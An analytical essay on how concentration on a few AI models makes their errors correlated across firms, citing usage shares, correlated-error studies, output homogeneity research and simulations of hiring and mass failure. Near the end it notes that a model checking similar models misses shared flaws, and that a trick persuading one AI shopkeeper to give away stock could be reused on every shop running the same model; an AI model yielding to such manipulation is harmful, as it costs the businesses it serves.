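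Counting money instead of tokens gives a different result, and spending is probably the better guide to which models do the work that customers value most. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports OpenRouter's figures for writing code, which accounts for 16.2% of spending on the platform. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 receives 22% of that money and the leading DeepSeek model only 5.2%, which puts D between about 10 and 14. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, receive about 15% of spending on OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

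These shares can change quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-weight use on OpenRouter in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model consistently had more than about 25% of that use, and open-weight models together handled about a third of all tokens. A single DeepSeek model now handles nearly as large a share of all tokens.

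Scientists' choices of model are concentrated too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, among research papers that used only one family of models, 22% used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen made up half of all open-weight choices. Google's open-weight family, Gemma, was used in 1.9% of the papers.

Variety within a firm can be much lower than in the economy as a whole. Only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter use two or more models, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, and the median application sends all its tokens to one model. An economy with a D of nine could consist of firms that each have a D of one. Using different models in different firms makes it less likely that all the firms fail together, but it doesn't help a firm catch its own mistakes.

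### Would copies grow apart?

D counts all copies of one mind as a single worker, however long they have lived apart. But Hanson expected copies to diverge, which might reduce the disadvantage he saw for large copy families in creative work. In 1994 he noted that identical twins differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart, and he expected a copy with a million siblings to try even harder to stand out.

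In his book, Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly. Most ems would feel secure in their clan and put their energy into identifying with their job and team. Since firms would also choose teammates who think differently, much of the variety would come from combining clans.

The comparison with twins is weak evidence about work. Twins with different friends and tastes can still make the same mistakes at work, such as misreading the same clause in a lease. A clan that sells standardised legal work also has a reason to discourage differences, because clients hire its lawyers for their predictability. Few completely new minds would join the workforce. Hanson thinks children would bring new perspectives, but that adult uploads could usually provide these more cheaply.

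Patel expects variety to come from specialised models that still share most of their facts. In a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*, he compares them to the cells of a body, which all carry the same DNA but each use only part of it. A plumbing model and a physics model might then do different jobs and still share false beliefs.

Patel also expects automated firms to innovate faster because they would employ millions of minds. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies innovate more when ideas spread easily through a large population of engaged minds. But a million copies would add much less to innovation if they tended to have the same ideas.

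### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms could try to increase variety by using models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models make the same mistakes. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%.

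Having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 8. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

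Picking at random may be too low a benchmark for matching errors. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, people would often choose it too, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they can share fewer errors even though a larger proportion of their errors match.

Shared errors limit what a firm gains by asking many workers the same question. Suppose that r is the correlation between the errors of two different workers, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If S is the sum of the squared shares, the number of independent judges that the workers are worth is

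D = 1/(S + r(1 − S))

Two randomly chosen opinions come from the same worker with probability S, in which case their errors match completely. Otherwise the errors overlap only to the extent r. If 1,000 copies contribute equally, S is 0.001, and if r is 0.2, D is about 5. Adding more copies hardly helps, because D can never exceed 1/r:

| Workers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
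| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

Suppose a bank asks 1,000 agents to value a house, and each valuation is typically wrong by $10,000. If the errors are independent, the average of the valuations is typically wrong by only about $300. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically wrong by about $4,500, the same as the average of five independent valuations.

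The 0.2 is only an illustration, but the last column uses a figure from Kim and colleagues. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with people's. Their results imply a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two typical models from different companies. That figure is probably too high, because they compared every model with the same human ratings. If the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, all the models would appear to make the same mistake.

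The same formula applies to copies that have grown apart. If years of separate experience reduced the correlation between the contract lawyer's copies to 0.5, a thousand of them judging the same question would still be worth only two independent lawyers. But they could handle a thousand different contracts, because the formula measures only the value of extra opinions.

### How similar are their ideas?

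Much work has no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then used these to score the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen wrote identical sentences.

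Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores overstate how alike the answers are. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, but a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief score about 0.7 because both are metaphors about time. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

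Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them used a river. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so this may not be a fault of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' creative answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

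Firms have several ways to get more variety, but none clearly solves the problem. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to vary a model's word choice, and 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that min-p increases variety at all, and got better results by changing the prompt. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could be due to chance.

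Further training doesn't necessarily make models differ in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama that can also process images gave the same wrong answers as a related text-only version 97% of the time. They also cite Wu and others, who found that a model's code varies less than the code it learned from, and that it varies even less in models fine-tuned on people's preferences. Fine-tuning on a firm's private data might have a different effect, since it would give each firm's workers different information.

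A manager could also give each copy a different document to read or a different approach to try. This would use Hanson's idea of combining different sources of information, and it seems more promising than giving every copy the same instruction to be original. But the agents would then have to share what they learned, and groups of agents often failed to do that in Anthropic's tests.

Less variety can slow progress even when it improves the average worker. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use a model of learning in which everyone copies the most skilled person they can find, with some error. If N people do this, the best of them will, on average, exceed the previous best by about

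β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Here α is how far copying typically falls short of the original, and β is how widely the results vary. For 1,000 learners, the first part of the formula is 7.5β. For a million learners whose results vary half as much, it is 7.2 times that same β. So if α is the same for both groups, a million similar copies would advance slightly more slowly than a thousand more varied workers.

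Zhong and colleagues apply the model to people who use AI. They assume that letting AI do most of a task halves both α and β, while only asking it for advice reduces α by 20% and β by 5%. In their simulation, the population that relied heavily on AI was more skilled at first, but the population that only asked for advice overtook it after 18 generations. In a mixed population, heavy users still did better than their neighbours, so heavy use spread. The size of each effect is an assumption. The model also leaves out deliberate experiments, which could let a firm of copies explore more widely than people who learn by imitation.

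### When many firms fail together

Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent, within and between firms, could make correlated mistakes that don't cancel out across the economy. Suppose there are 10,000 bookkeeping firms, and each model they use has a 1% chance a year of a fault that bankrupts every firm relying on it. If the models fail independently and have equal numbers of users, the average number of failures is the same however many models there are, but the worst year is very different:

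| Models in use | Average failures a year | Firms lost when a model fails | Chance that any model fails in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 9 | 100 | 1,111 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

When 100 firms fail, their customers can hire other bookkeepers and their lenders can usually absorb the loss. If all 10,000 fail on the same day, customers have nobody left to hire, and the lenders may fail too. The damage can therefore rise much faster than the number of bankruptcies. The calculation also understates the risk of using nine models if they share errors as often as those in Kim and colleagues' study.

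Hadfield and Koh's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse, because the programs that normally buy when others sell could bear little risk and didn't buy enough to offset the selling. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day. The crash is evidence that automated firms can hit similar limits together, but it isn't a direct test of what happens when they share a model, because the programs were not copies of one agent.

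Frequent updates create another risk, because a fault in a new model reaches every firm at once if they all adopt it on the day it comes out. If firms switched at different times, the later ones could learn from the earlier ones' problems. Firms using an open-weight model can keep the old version for as long as they like, while those renting a model usually depend on its developer to keep the old version available.

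Shared judgments can also harm people without bankrupting any firm. Kim and colleagues simulated job markets in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% would get no interviews. Some of those applicants may deserve rejection, but every firm would also reject a good candidate whom the model misjudged.

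In another of their simulations, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were more accurate. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. A firm therefore has good reason to choose the most accurate model available, even if its rivals use it too, because it benefits from the accuracy while others share the added risk of a mass failure.

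### One repair for every office

Sameness also makes mistakes much easier to correct. Suppose each of 1,000 bookkeeping offices has a flaw that costs its clients $100 a day, and each office has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing its flaw on any given day. If all the flaws are different, each lasts 1,000 days on average, and together they cost $100 million. If every office has the same flaw and they share repairs, one of them will notice it after 1.6 days on average, and the total cost is about $160,000.

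This advantage depends on somebody noticing the flaw. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An automated firm that checks its bookkeepers with a similar model might therefore never find the flaw. Quick repair also helps little if the flaw does all its damage on the first day.

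Identical workers are also easier to predict. A firm can test one copy on 1,000 difficult cases and learn how all the others would handle them, whereas 1,000 human bookkeepers would each need their own test. Hanson expects ems themselves to benefit, since they could watch older copies in the same job to see how their own lives would probably turn out, and their clans could coach them using statistics from similar copies. He adds that this advice may be less useful where a team has developed its own culture.

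Some job applicants would benefit from sameness too. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the people who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the strongest applicants received several offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Sending 30 instead of one made applicants about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

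Predictability also helps people who want to cheat. A customer who talks one AI shopkeeper into giving away its stock can try the same words in every other shop that uses the same model and instructions. If the shops report the trick, the developer can block it everywhere with one update, but until then all of them are at risk.
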